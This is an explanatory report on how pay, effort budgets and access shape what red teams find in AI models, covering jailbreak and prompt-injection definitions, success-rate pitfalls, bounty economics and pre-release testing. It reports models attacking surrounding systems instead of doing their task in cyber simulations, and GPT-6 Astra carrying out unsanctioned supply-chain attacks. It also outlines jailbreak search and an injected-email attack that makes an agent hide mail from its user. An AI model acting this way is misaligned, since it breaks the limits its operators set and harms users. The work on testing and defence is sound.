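# How effort budgets and incentives shape which AI model failures red teams discover

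## What does a red team look for, and what does an effort budget buy?

Red teaming means searching an AI model or its safeguards for failures, as an adversary would, but with the developer's permission or in the public interest. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, calls it a "structured testing effort", often done in collaboration with the developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few AI researchers without a background in one of those earlier fields knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

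Much red teaming looks for misuse, with testers trying to get a model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack when its developer wants it to refuse. Some of it looks for ways an outsider might turn an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser, against its own users. Red teams also find failures that nobody had listed in advance. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. How much a team finds depends on what its members are paid for and on its effort budget, which is the hours, queries, computing power or money available for the search.

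### Basic terms

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and instructs it never to give away an ending. Its safeguards are all the measures meant to prevent that: training the chatbot to refuse, a filter that scans replies for the culprit's name, and a monitor that flags users who keep asking. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a user the ending anyway. Frontier models have the same kinds of safeguards against giving dangerous help.

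A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests, though each programme sets its own threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a single prompt that gets answers to all five biology questions in a set without setting off moderation. A method that worked on four out of five questions would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

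In a prompt injection, a third party tries to make a model act against its user by planting instructions in material the model reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

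Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If testers make 200 tries at the library's chatbot and get six endings, the rate is 3%. But studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, in which participants could try an attack, see the model's reaction and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Participants made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of tries or 12.8% of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an overall rate of 12.7% for an earlier Gray Swan contest, but that rate is per user session. Dividing that contest's roughly 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. Nearly all of the gap between 12.7% and 3.2% therefore comes from the denominator,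 but someone who compared the two figures directly would think agents had become four times safer in less than a year.

### Three arrangements

In a paid engagement, testers receive money for their time, regardless of what they find. They may be employees, contractors or a commissioned institute. A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay for each finding that meets published conditions. OpenAI's current biology bounty, for instance, offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (OpenAI, 2026). A competition is a time-limited contest in which prizes depend on scores, ranks or being first. Sponsors usually fund a fixed prize pool, such as the $300,000 for Gray Swan's newest contest, reported in October in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

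In practice, some bounties work like contests. OpenAI promised its $25,000 GPT-5.5 reward to the first person to answer all five questions, which makes that bounty a race. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "public bug bounty" on prompt injection, sponsored by several AI companies, that has a three-week deadline, as a contest would.

Whoever pays has a large say in the scope. OpenAI's internal teams first decide which areas to test, although Ahmad and colleagues note that outside experts can then widen or sharpen the list. The company also chooses which version of the model testers see. In a bounty, the company writes the challenge. Gray Swan designed the scenarios for the late 2025 contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models were the targets.

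Judging varies more. After an engagement, OpenAI's staff decide which examples break an existing policy and, where no policy applies, whether to write one. OpenAI also triages reports to its general safety bounty, so it assesses claims that it would have to pay. Contests with hundreds of thousands of entries need faster judges. Gray Swan used programs to check the agent's actions and an AI model to score the agent's visible reply. In Gray Swan's earlier contest, held that spring, participants could appeal to human experts at the government institutes.

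OpenAI discloses selected red teaming details in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. Participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, reply and finding. After the late-2025 contest, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. The British and American government institutes received everything, and the public got 95 attacks that had worked on one open model but on no closed one. Outsiders therefore tend to know far more about competitions than about bounties, which makes the two hard to compare evenly.

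All three arrangements can use automated search, in which software or another AI model generates attacks and often grades the results. Ahmad and colleagues also describe mixed methods, where people write a first set of prompts and a model generates more from them. Some organisers forbid automation. Huntr's small contest *Spill the Toolbox*, for example, bans anyone who does not type every attack by hand.

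### Units of effort

Organisers of red-teaming engagements tend to count person-hours, because they pay for testers' time. Studies of automated attacks count queries (requests sent to the model) or the computing power used in the search. These measures are hard to convert into one another. Even an hour of a virologist's work is not equivalent to an hour of a novice's, and their relative value changes over time. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge an answer and more effort to obtain a bad one.

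An attack with a large query budget can succeed without any ingenuity. If one request succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent repeats succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. One method scored 89% with 392 attempts per harmful request, and the other scored 31% with one attempt. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the scores are weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older open model, Llama 2, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached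 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Dollars look like a common currency, and they are the unit that Timm and colleagues chose. Their estimate multiplies the price of one query by the number of candidate attacks an attacker works through before one succeeds, and by the number of queries it takes to check each candidate. For xAI's Grok 4.5 and the domain of cyberattacks, this one project yields three different prices:

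- $24, the figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is an average: total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.
- $206 is the expected cost for an attacker who needs only one, and who screens each candidate on eight requests before testing the survivors on about a hundred.
- $954 is the cost for an attacker who skips the screening.

The prices differ by a factor of forty, although the model and the attacks are the same in each case. All three prices exclude the labour of building the toolkit, because they are calculated for an attacker who already has it. Prize money is no better as a measure of effort. Gray Swan's late-2025 contest had a pool of $40,000, or about 15 cents per try, but that figure doesn't reflect the hours its 464 participants put in.

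One way around the problem is to measure each method's effort in its own unit. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that take several turns of conversation, divides the average effort per target by the success rate. For example, twenty queries per target at a 10% success rate comes to 200 queries per jailbreak. Dividing that figure by the equivalent one for an undefended model cancels the unit and shows how many times as much effort the method takes against a defended model. The ratio still can't be used to convert one team's hours into another team's queries.

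### Successes and failure classes

Testers might hand in 100 successful attacks on the library's chatbot, 50 that work because the filter on replies checks only English text and 50 that work because the chatbot accepts any user's claim to be a librarian. A failure class is a group of successful attacks that share one underlying weakness, so these 100 attacks fall into only two failure classes, and two repairs would stop them all.

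Dziemian and colleagues found a similar pattern in real contest data. One participant submitted 63 successful attacks that were minor variations on one template. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Timm and colleagues measure this kind of redundancy. They treat each jailbreak as a set of component techniques, and define the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For n equally reliable jailbreaks, the effective number is n² divided by the sum of the overlaps across all ordered pairs, counting each jailbreak's overlap with itself as 1. If the library's attacks overlap completely within each group of fifty and not at all between the groups, the effective number is 10,000 / 5,000 = 2. Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of one half between every pair have an effective number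 of 100 / 55, or about 1.8.

This measure compares attacks, but a failure class is a property of the model. Two attacks with no component in common may exploit the same weakness, and the formula would count them as two classes. It is usually better to test which attacks a fix stops. If one fix stops a batch of attacks, they probably belong to the same class.

### Why findings are a sample

A red team's findings depend on where people looked as well as on what is wrong with the model. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes a tester at a large social media platform whose team works from a fixed list of keywords. The team is unlikely to record a harm that the keywords don't cover, however common it is.

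The method of search matters as well. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks, or about 6%. When an experienced red teamer chose 500 combinations from the same stock, 385 of them, or 77%, were universal. Both searches tended to do best on the same pairings of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten pairings. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. That may be right, but the study's design made this overlap likely, because both searches drew on the same 67 techniques and spread their attempts evenly over the same 23 core strategies. An expert without those constraints might have targeted different weak points.

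In an open contest, the participants decide where to direct their effort. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and that some may have used one strategy for many of their attempts. They found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it, so the ranking of models is probably sound, but the tally of which strategies work best is less reliable.

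Judges also miss some of the failures that red teams find. The automated judge in the FAR.AI tests missed about 24% of the responses that human reviewers counted as jailbroken, and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, even a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. They evidently aren't, since FAR.AI recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks.

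One success proves that a failure exists, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues describe some red teaming as an "existence proof". A search that finds nothing proves much less. The FAR.AI tests found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By a standard statistical rule, zero successes in 1,000 random draws gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the possible combinations would work. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so zero successes is compatible with about 300,000 working ones. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the rule gives no bound on how many of those would work.

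Do engagements, bounties and competitions sample a model's failures differently, so that each finds some that the others miss? And when has a developer sampled enough to release the model?

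## How do payment rules change where a red teamer looks?

Payment rules can determine whether a tester with a free week is better off reworking an attack that already succeeds or looking for a weakness that nobody has described. Reworking an attack is almost sure to produce something. Searching for a new weakness usually produces nothing, but when it works, the developer may learn far more.

### A 40-hour example

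Suppose the tester has 40 hours. Adapting a known attack will produce 80 successes, all in one failure class. Looking for a new failure class has a 2% chance of finding one and otherwise produces nothing. The table shows the tester's expected pay for the week under three rules. The third rule uses $25,000, the amount OpenAI promised the winner of its GPT-5.5 race.

| Payment rule | Adapting a known attack | Seeking a new failure class |
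|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $20 per success | $1,600 | $0.40 |
| $25,000 for a new class | $0 | $500 |

Testers paid by the hour earn the same whether they look for new classes of failure or variants of known ones, so the client's instructions decide which they look for. A client who wants new classes can ask for them, and at these odds will pay for an average of fifty such weeks, or $200,000, per class. But a client can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from an idle one, so a tester who hopes for another contract has some reason to report many variants even when asked for new classes.

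At $20 per success, a tester can expect to earn 4,000 times as much from adapting a known attack as from seeking a new class of failure. Raising the rate doesn't change that ratio, because both sums rise in proportion. The finder of a new class can go on to produce variants of it, but this doesn't help much. Even if the discovery brought 80 successes at once, a 2% chance of it would be worth only $32, compared with $1,600 for adapting the known attack. Fixing the known weakness would give the tester more reason to look elsewhere, because the $1,600 would no longer be available.

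A bounty that pays only for new classes removes the reward for variants, but $500 is poor pay for a week's work. The prize would have to be $200,000 to match the hourly wage, which is the same cost for fifty weeks' labour as before. Compared with hourly pay, a bounty shifts the cost of the 49 unsuccessful weeks from the client to the testers.

The $25,000 offer still makes sense for some people. A tester with a 16% chance of success would earn the full $4,000 on average, and a student who could otherwise make $10 an hour would make slightly more, at $12.50. *On Bounties and Boffins*, an essay by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, compares living off software bounties to quitting a job to play poker. Trail of Bits thinks students and residents of poorer countries, where dollars go further, have the most reason to take part.

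When prizes depend on rank, an extra hour of work is worth the prize money at stake multiplied by how much that hour raises the contestant's chance of moving up a place. This gives someone just behind the leader much more reason to keep working than someone far behind, so effort concentrates among the likely winners. If the score counts successes, the leaders will mostly adapt attacks that already work. A contestant who is far behind may as well gamble on finding a new class of failure, since nothing else could close the gap. Organisers can weaken the leaders' incentive to adapt known attacks by giving variants few or no points.

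### Rivals and duplicates

Most bounties pay only for the first valid report. Suppose N people look for the same new class of failure, each has an independent chance p of finding it within the week, and everyone who finds it is equally likely to be first. Each searcher's chance of collecting the prize is then (1 − (1 − p)^N) / N. If p is 2% and the prize is $25,000, a searcher's expected winnings are $500 when searching alone, $457 as one of ten, and $217 as one of a hundred.

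The sponsor benefits from this. Together, a hundred searchers have an 87% chance of finding the class, at an expected cost of about $21,700. Paying for their 4,000 hours at the hourly rate would cost $400,000.

Rivals reduce the expected payoff from an easy finding much more than from a hard one. If each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the easy class, going from one searcher to ten cuts each searcher's expected payoff by 80%, compared with 9% for the hard class. A race therefore gives people a reason to search where fewer others are looking. This calculation assumes that they search independently. If all ten run the same tool, they all find the class or all miss it, and each can expect only $50, so an unusual method is worth more than a good one that everybody has.

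Software bounty hunters describe incentives both to adapt known attacks and to avoid looking where others look. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 24 of them. Three said that duplicates mainly trouble people who go after easy bugs. Four described trying a published exploit on other companies' programmes, and one remarked that everyone else does so too. Three said they look mainly at what a programme pays for low- and medium-severity bugs, chiefly because they don't expect to find anything critical. For them, as for the tester with the 2% chance, the size of the top prize hardly matters.

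### Do larger bounties find more?

Economists measure the response to pay by the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in findings for each 1% change in reward. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimates it from the records of HackerOne, a large bounty platform and Ng's employer. The data include more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes between August 2014 and January 2020, and cover over 50,000 valid reports. Sridhar and Ng regress a programme's valid reports in a month on the logarithm of its bounty, controlling for the programme's age, industry and other traits. The coefficient is about 0.7 to 0.8, so doubling the bounty is associated with roughly half an additional report per month. Because the median programme receives four reports a month, they put the elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 and conclude that hunters are motivated largely by things other than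 money.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Sridhar and Ng had no reliable measure of severity or scope, so a critical flaw counts the same as a trivial one, and they say the figure is probably too low. They used statistical instruments to correct for reverse causation in two other variables, but not in the bounty. If companies raise their bounties when reports decline, higher bounties will seem less effective than they are.

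Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* found a similarly weak link in public data from early 2019, where the average bounty accounted for about 5% of the variation in report numbers between programmes. The average programme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, for 156 valid reports, or about $540 per report. At the example's hourly rate, $84,000 would buy 21 weeks of testing. Costs varied widely, with PayPal's new programme costing more than $3,700 a day.

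Walshe and Simpson estimate that 13 of the 156 reports would be critical, and give $7,924 as the average payment for a critical report. Those figures can't both describe the average programme, because 13 such payments would exceed its total annual cost. The severity data come from reports that companies chose to disclose, which are probably more serious or better paid than usual. The cost figure also leaves out platform fees and the staff time spent sorting reports.

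The best case for bigger prizes comes from Google. In July 2024 it raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the reward for the least sensitive unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, all of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people. The elasticity depended heavily on what they counted:

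- For vulnerabilities of high or critical severity it was 0.24, close to the HackerOne estimate.
- For reports of exceptional quality it was 1.34, as their number rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month.
- For the most sensitive systems it was 7.24, though with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 32.

These are small numbers, and the immediate jump when rewards changed was statistically clear only for the most sensitive systems, which gained three reports a month. Still, two Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no comparable rise. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, though a few of them were unusually productive. Veterans' share of the high-value findings rose. The share of all findings that fell in a middle tier decreased.

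This is compatible with a low overall elasticity, because a few more excellent reports barely change a count dominated by ordinary ones, and the larger prize mostly moved experts from one kind of target to another. The 40-hour example suggests why experts responded. At $31,337, a search pays more than the hourly wage on average only for someone with at least a 13% chance of success, while at $101,010 a 4% chance is enough. Neither prize is enough for the tester with a 2% chance. HackerOne's programme managers likewise told Sridhar and Ng that beginners respond least to price and the best hackers most.

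Trail of Bits, reviewing a study of Facebook's programme and 61 on HackerOne, calculates that the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs earned 39% of the bounties. Even the top 1% averaged only $34,255 a year from Facebook and $16,544 from the HackerOne programmes. Trail of Bits suspects that many of them have other jobs, specialise in a few types of bug and use scanners that alert them when a suitable programme opens. If so, some of the most productive hunters are mainly adapting known attacks.

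The study that Trail of Bits reviewed proposes paying grants to talented people even if they find nothing. According to Sridhar and Ng, Google does something similar by combining a retainer for established hackers with bonuses for results. In one example, a $2,000 retainer plus a chance at a $100,000 bounty would pay the tester $4,000 on average, and the client and the tester would share the risk.

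### Motives other than money

If money explains so little of the number of reports, hunters must have other reasons for doing the work too. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 hunters to rate the benefits of the work, and turned the ratings into a "worth" for each benefit. The probability that a hunter ranks one benefit above another is its worth divided by the sum of the two. Money came first at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Reputation came second to last at 0.048. A hunter would rank money above learning only 53% of the time, but above reputation 80% of the time.

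This fits the low elasticity but counts against a common explanation of it. Walshe and Simpson suggest that unpaid hunters work for reputation, which brings invitations to private programmes, but the hunters in the survey say they care much more about learning. They may understate how much reputation matters to them. The survey also sampled people who had stayed in a paid market, so it probably overstates how much money matters to the wider group of people who might search for flaws.

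Curiosity doesn't always lead people to look somewhere new. When choosing a programme, hunters gave more weight to familiarity with the technology (0.113) than to the chance of learning an unfamiliar one (0.064). One interviewee sometimes looked for unpaid programmes because flaws are easy to find in them.

In their answers, hunters gave little weight to whether a programme allows disclosure, yet they rated reading other people's disclosed reports as one of the most useful things a platform offers. A company that demands secrecy, as OpenAI does in its GPT-5.5 bounty, may therefore lose few participants but deprive all of them of reports they could learn from. Publication also has a drawback, because others then try the published exploits everywhere else.

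### When reports cost almost nothing

All these calculations treat the tester's time as the scarce resource. But AI tools can now write a plausible report in seconds, which makes the recipient's time scarce instead. Suppose a report costs 10 cents to generate and one in a thousand earns $500. The sender makes an average profit of 40 cents per report. If each false report takes an hour to disprove, the recipient spends about a thousand hours for each valid finding.

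The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first tried milder remedies, according to LWN. When a form asked people to declare their use of AI, they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project would stop paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

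The junk reports then largely stopped, but the total volume rose. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI. Some 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before the surge in junk. Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement in quality, rather than the end of payment. The tools improved in the same months, and maintainers of more than twenty other projects, which can't all have just closed a bounty, told Stenberg that they had noticed the same trend.

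People kept reporting serious flaws without pay. According to Stenberg's blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), one report that arrived before the October release revealed curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. By then the maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess the reports.

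Money is not the only reason for exaggerated claims. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with no bounty at stake. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, though they had recently raised their bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

Other programmes closed or tightened their rules because they received too many worthless reports or more findings than they could fix. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because it was also receiving too many poor reports. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery'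 From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme for open-source software, and said the reason was that there were more findings than could be fixed. The Node.js project relied on that scheme and now accepts reports without paying for them.

Platforms have also made it harder to submit reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several restrictions. GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw, Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam, and Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a payment. Oyama and colleagues then ask whether such restrictions benefit the companies whose software is being tested.

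In their model, expert researchers and criminal attackers race to find the same severe flaws. If all of them search equally hard, each has the same chance of being first, so every extra researcher lowers the expected payoff of the others. Researchers keep joining until that payoff, minus the cost of their effort, equals the cost of clearing the hurdle. A higher hurdle therefore reduces the number of researchers but doesn't affect the attackers, who never file reports.

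In the main numerical example, raising the hurdle by 36% cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search 17% harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort still falls by 60%. The company saves money on bounties and on reading reports, but loses more to attackers. It gains overall only if the reading created by each unit of search effort exceeds 0.21 in the model's own units, which have no dollar equivalent. That threshold rises to 0.85 when a successful attack does about three times the damage, so hurdles are most likely to hurt the companies with the most to lose. These companies may not notice, since each remaining researcher succeeds more often even as the group finds less. A company that can adjust its bounty never gains from the hurdle in this example, because it could reduce the number of researchers more cheaply by paying less.

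However, the model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of hurdles. Its parameters also come from an earlier theoretical paper rather than from data. When Oyama and colleagues assume that attackers gain less from a flaw, hurdles can switch from harmful to beneficial at the same reading burden. The model is better evidence that hurdles do some hidden harm than that the harm outweighs the benefit.

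In AI red teaming, the case for restricting entry depends largely on how easily the organiser can check a claim. When software can rerun an attack and score the result, as in Gray Swan's contests, bad submissions are easy to reject, and a barrier to entry mainly drives away people who might have found something. A biology bounty in which specialists must read every answer has more reason to restrict who can enter.

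## What do paid engagements find?

Hourly pay doesn't favour one target over another, so what paid testers find depends heavily on what the client asks for and how much access it grants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 frontier models in its first two years.

### From scoping to retesting

An engagement begins with a choice of domains. Ahmad and colleagues recommend asking, for each domain, who might be harmed, how, and by whom. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. These choices determine whom OpenAI recruits. Scientists tested how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, while other domains call for people who know medicine, law or a region's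 politics. In-house testers can make a first pass to show outsiders where to concentrate, or do all the testing when legal or trade-secret concerns rule out outside access.

The developer then decides which version of the model to hand over. An early version with no safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but it can be awkward to use, and the results may be obsolete by the time training ends. A version with most of its safeguards gives a better idea of what users will be able to do, though it may still lack the systems that detect and ban abusive accounts. Red teams can test the full set of safeguards only in the released product, when the public is already using it.

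Instructions and tools also affect how testers search for failures. When OpenAI wants to learn about unfamiliar risks, it often lets testers explore freely. For a more structured test, it can specify the threat and the format of the findings. API access lets testers run many attacks automatically, while testing in the chat window is closer to how people ordinarily use the model. Testers usually record the prompt and response, assign a category and risk level, and explain their rating.

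SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before the model's public release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied several variants, some with full production safeguards, one without the classifiers (separate programs that scan for dangerous biology), and one with no biological safeguards.

SecureBio sent preliminary findings after four days. In one test, it asked an agent to get around the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. With the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, and the new variant without classifiers refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the release.

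Someone testing only the public product would have missed this failure, because the variants with production safeguards refused every request. The failure still mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for approved researchers. The retest is less informative than the original finding because SecureBio reports the improvement on the same benchmark that exposed the problem. A narrow fix could raise that score without changing how the model handles other dangerous requests.

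Findings can remain useful after an engagement ends. OpenAI turned testers' prompts for DALL-E 3 into a larger automated test by having GPT-4 write similar ones. It also reruns old jailbreaks against new models, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Reusing findings is much cheaper than hiring the testers again, but it mostly checks for failures that somebody has already found.

### How long does a jailbreak take?

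AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI red team member Davies (2025), adds times for different types of request and different companies.

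| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Older and newer model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Other harms and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Latest models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is real progress, but the two times measure different activities. The testers used a public attack they already knew on the older model, but had to invent a jailbreak for the newer one. The time might still have risen from minutes to hours if the developer had only blocked the public attack. AISI's description of the change as "forty times as much expert effort" therefore doesn't mean that every route into the model became forty times as hard.

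There is also only one search time for each model, 10 minutes for the older and 7 hours for the newer. If a tester is equally likely to succeed in every minute of a search, search times vary so much that these two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with the newer model being anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600 times as hard. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the 10-minute result wasn't luck and anyone who knew the public attack could have repeated it.

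The measured time doesn't include the years the testers spent learning their trade. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Davies also says that the experts devise more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve. If so, the 40-fold increase understates how much the safeguards improved against attackers of constant skill. Access also affects how long an attack takes, because a tester who can see which safeguard blocked an attempt knows what to change, while an ordinary user may see only a refusal. Davies calls the measure "pretty rough" and says the team is working on better ones.

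The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes is easier to interpret, because both times come from a single model. Davies attributes the gap to companies' investment in defending against a narrow set of biological requests. A red team would have found this model hard to jailbreak if it tested only biology and easy if it tested only other harms. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

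More recently, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked particular attacks without removing the weaknesses behind them. These tests don't show whether the 7-hour figure for biology has changed, because they cover a different domain.

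### Hours, testers and findings

An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5, released in August 2025, had undergone about 5,000 hours of internal and external red teaming, SC Media reported. That is 125 weeks of 40 hours. If testers had a 2% chance per week of finding a new failure class, as in the earlier example, they would find 2.5 classes on average in that time and have an 8% chance of finding none. At least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release. The red teaming may nevertheless have been productive, since OpenAI's testers could have found and fixed many failures before the release, and may have concentrated on more dangerous requests.

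OpenAI's 2026 system cards put more emphasis on computing time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured on a chip equivalent to Nvidia's A100, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for the later model, but that figure covers only one part of the automated work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attack software tests more effectively for a given amount of computing. The two totals therefore don't establish whether OpenAI searched GPT-6 Astra more or less thoroughly than GPT-5.6.

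In GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build software exploits, and the company added defences against them. Many of these searches used the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI also gave four red-teaming companies a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. The companies combined human and automated methods and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

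Those criteria are demanding because a jailbreak has to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid without impairing the model too much. For cyberattacks, OpenAI checks the impairment with ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns known software flaws into working exploits. The four companies may therefore have found attacks that obtained some forbidden help but were too narrow or too damaging to the model's performance to count.

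OpenAI gives no headcount or hours for the four companies' work, so readers can't tell whether their null result is weak or very strong evidence. Suppose a qualifying jailbreak exists, and that a tester would need 100 hours on average to find it, with the same chance of success in each hour. If each company spent 40 hours and they searched independently, there is a 20% chance that all four would miss it. If each spent 400 hours, the chance is about one in nine million.

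SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra are easier to interpret because the results are percentages of a fixed set of requests. With safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. The 17.1% of hazardous requests it didn't refuse weren't all serious failures, since SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that answers can differ considerably in risk.

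### What the arrangement favours and misses

Paid engagements are well suited to testing for severe harms that a client can name in advance. A company that wants to know whether its model helps with virology can hire virologists, give them a version without safeguards, pay them even if they find nothing, and ask them to document what they tried. A bounty hunter who finds nothing has nothing to submit, so the sponsor may never learn that they looked.

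Paid engagements are expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that smaller organisations may be unable to afford them at scale. These engagements usually miss failures that take longer to find than the contract allows. They also miss many failures outside the chosen domains, although open-ended exploration can find some of these. Findings can go out of date when a developer changes the model afterwards. OpenAI has partly addressed this by having AISI test its biological safeguards continuously since May 2025, without tying the work to any one launch. Deadlines can also move. OpenAI says it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.

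Results also depend on which scenarios the testers build, even within one domain. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated a cybersecurity exam in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. AISI also tested Astra before release, but with different simulations and the cyber classifiers off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol.

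Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well in one simulation and badly in another. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra was the safer model in this respect. On 9 September, nearly three weeks before AISI published, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's results support that warning and are a good reason to let outside testers write some of the scenarios.

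### Dependence on the client

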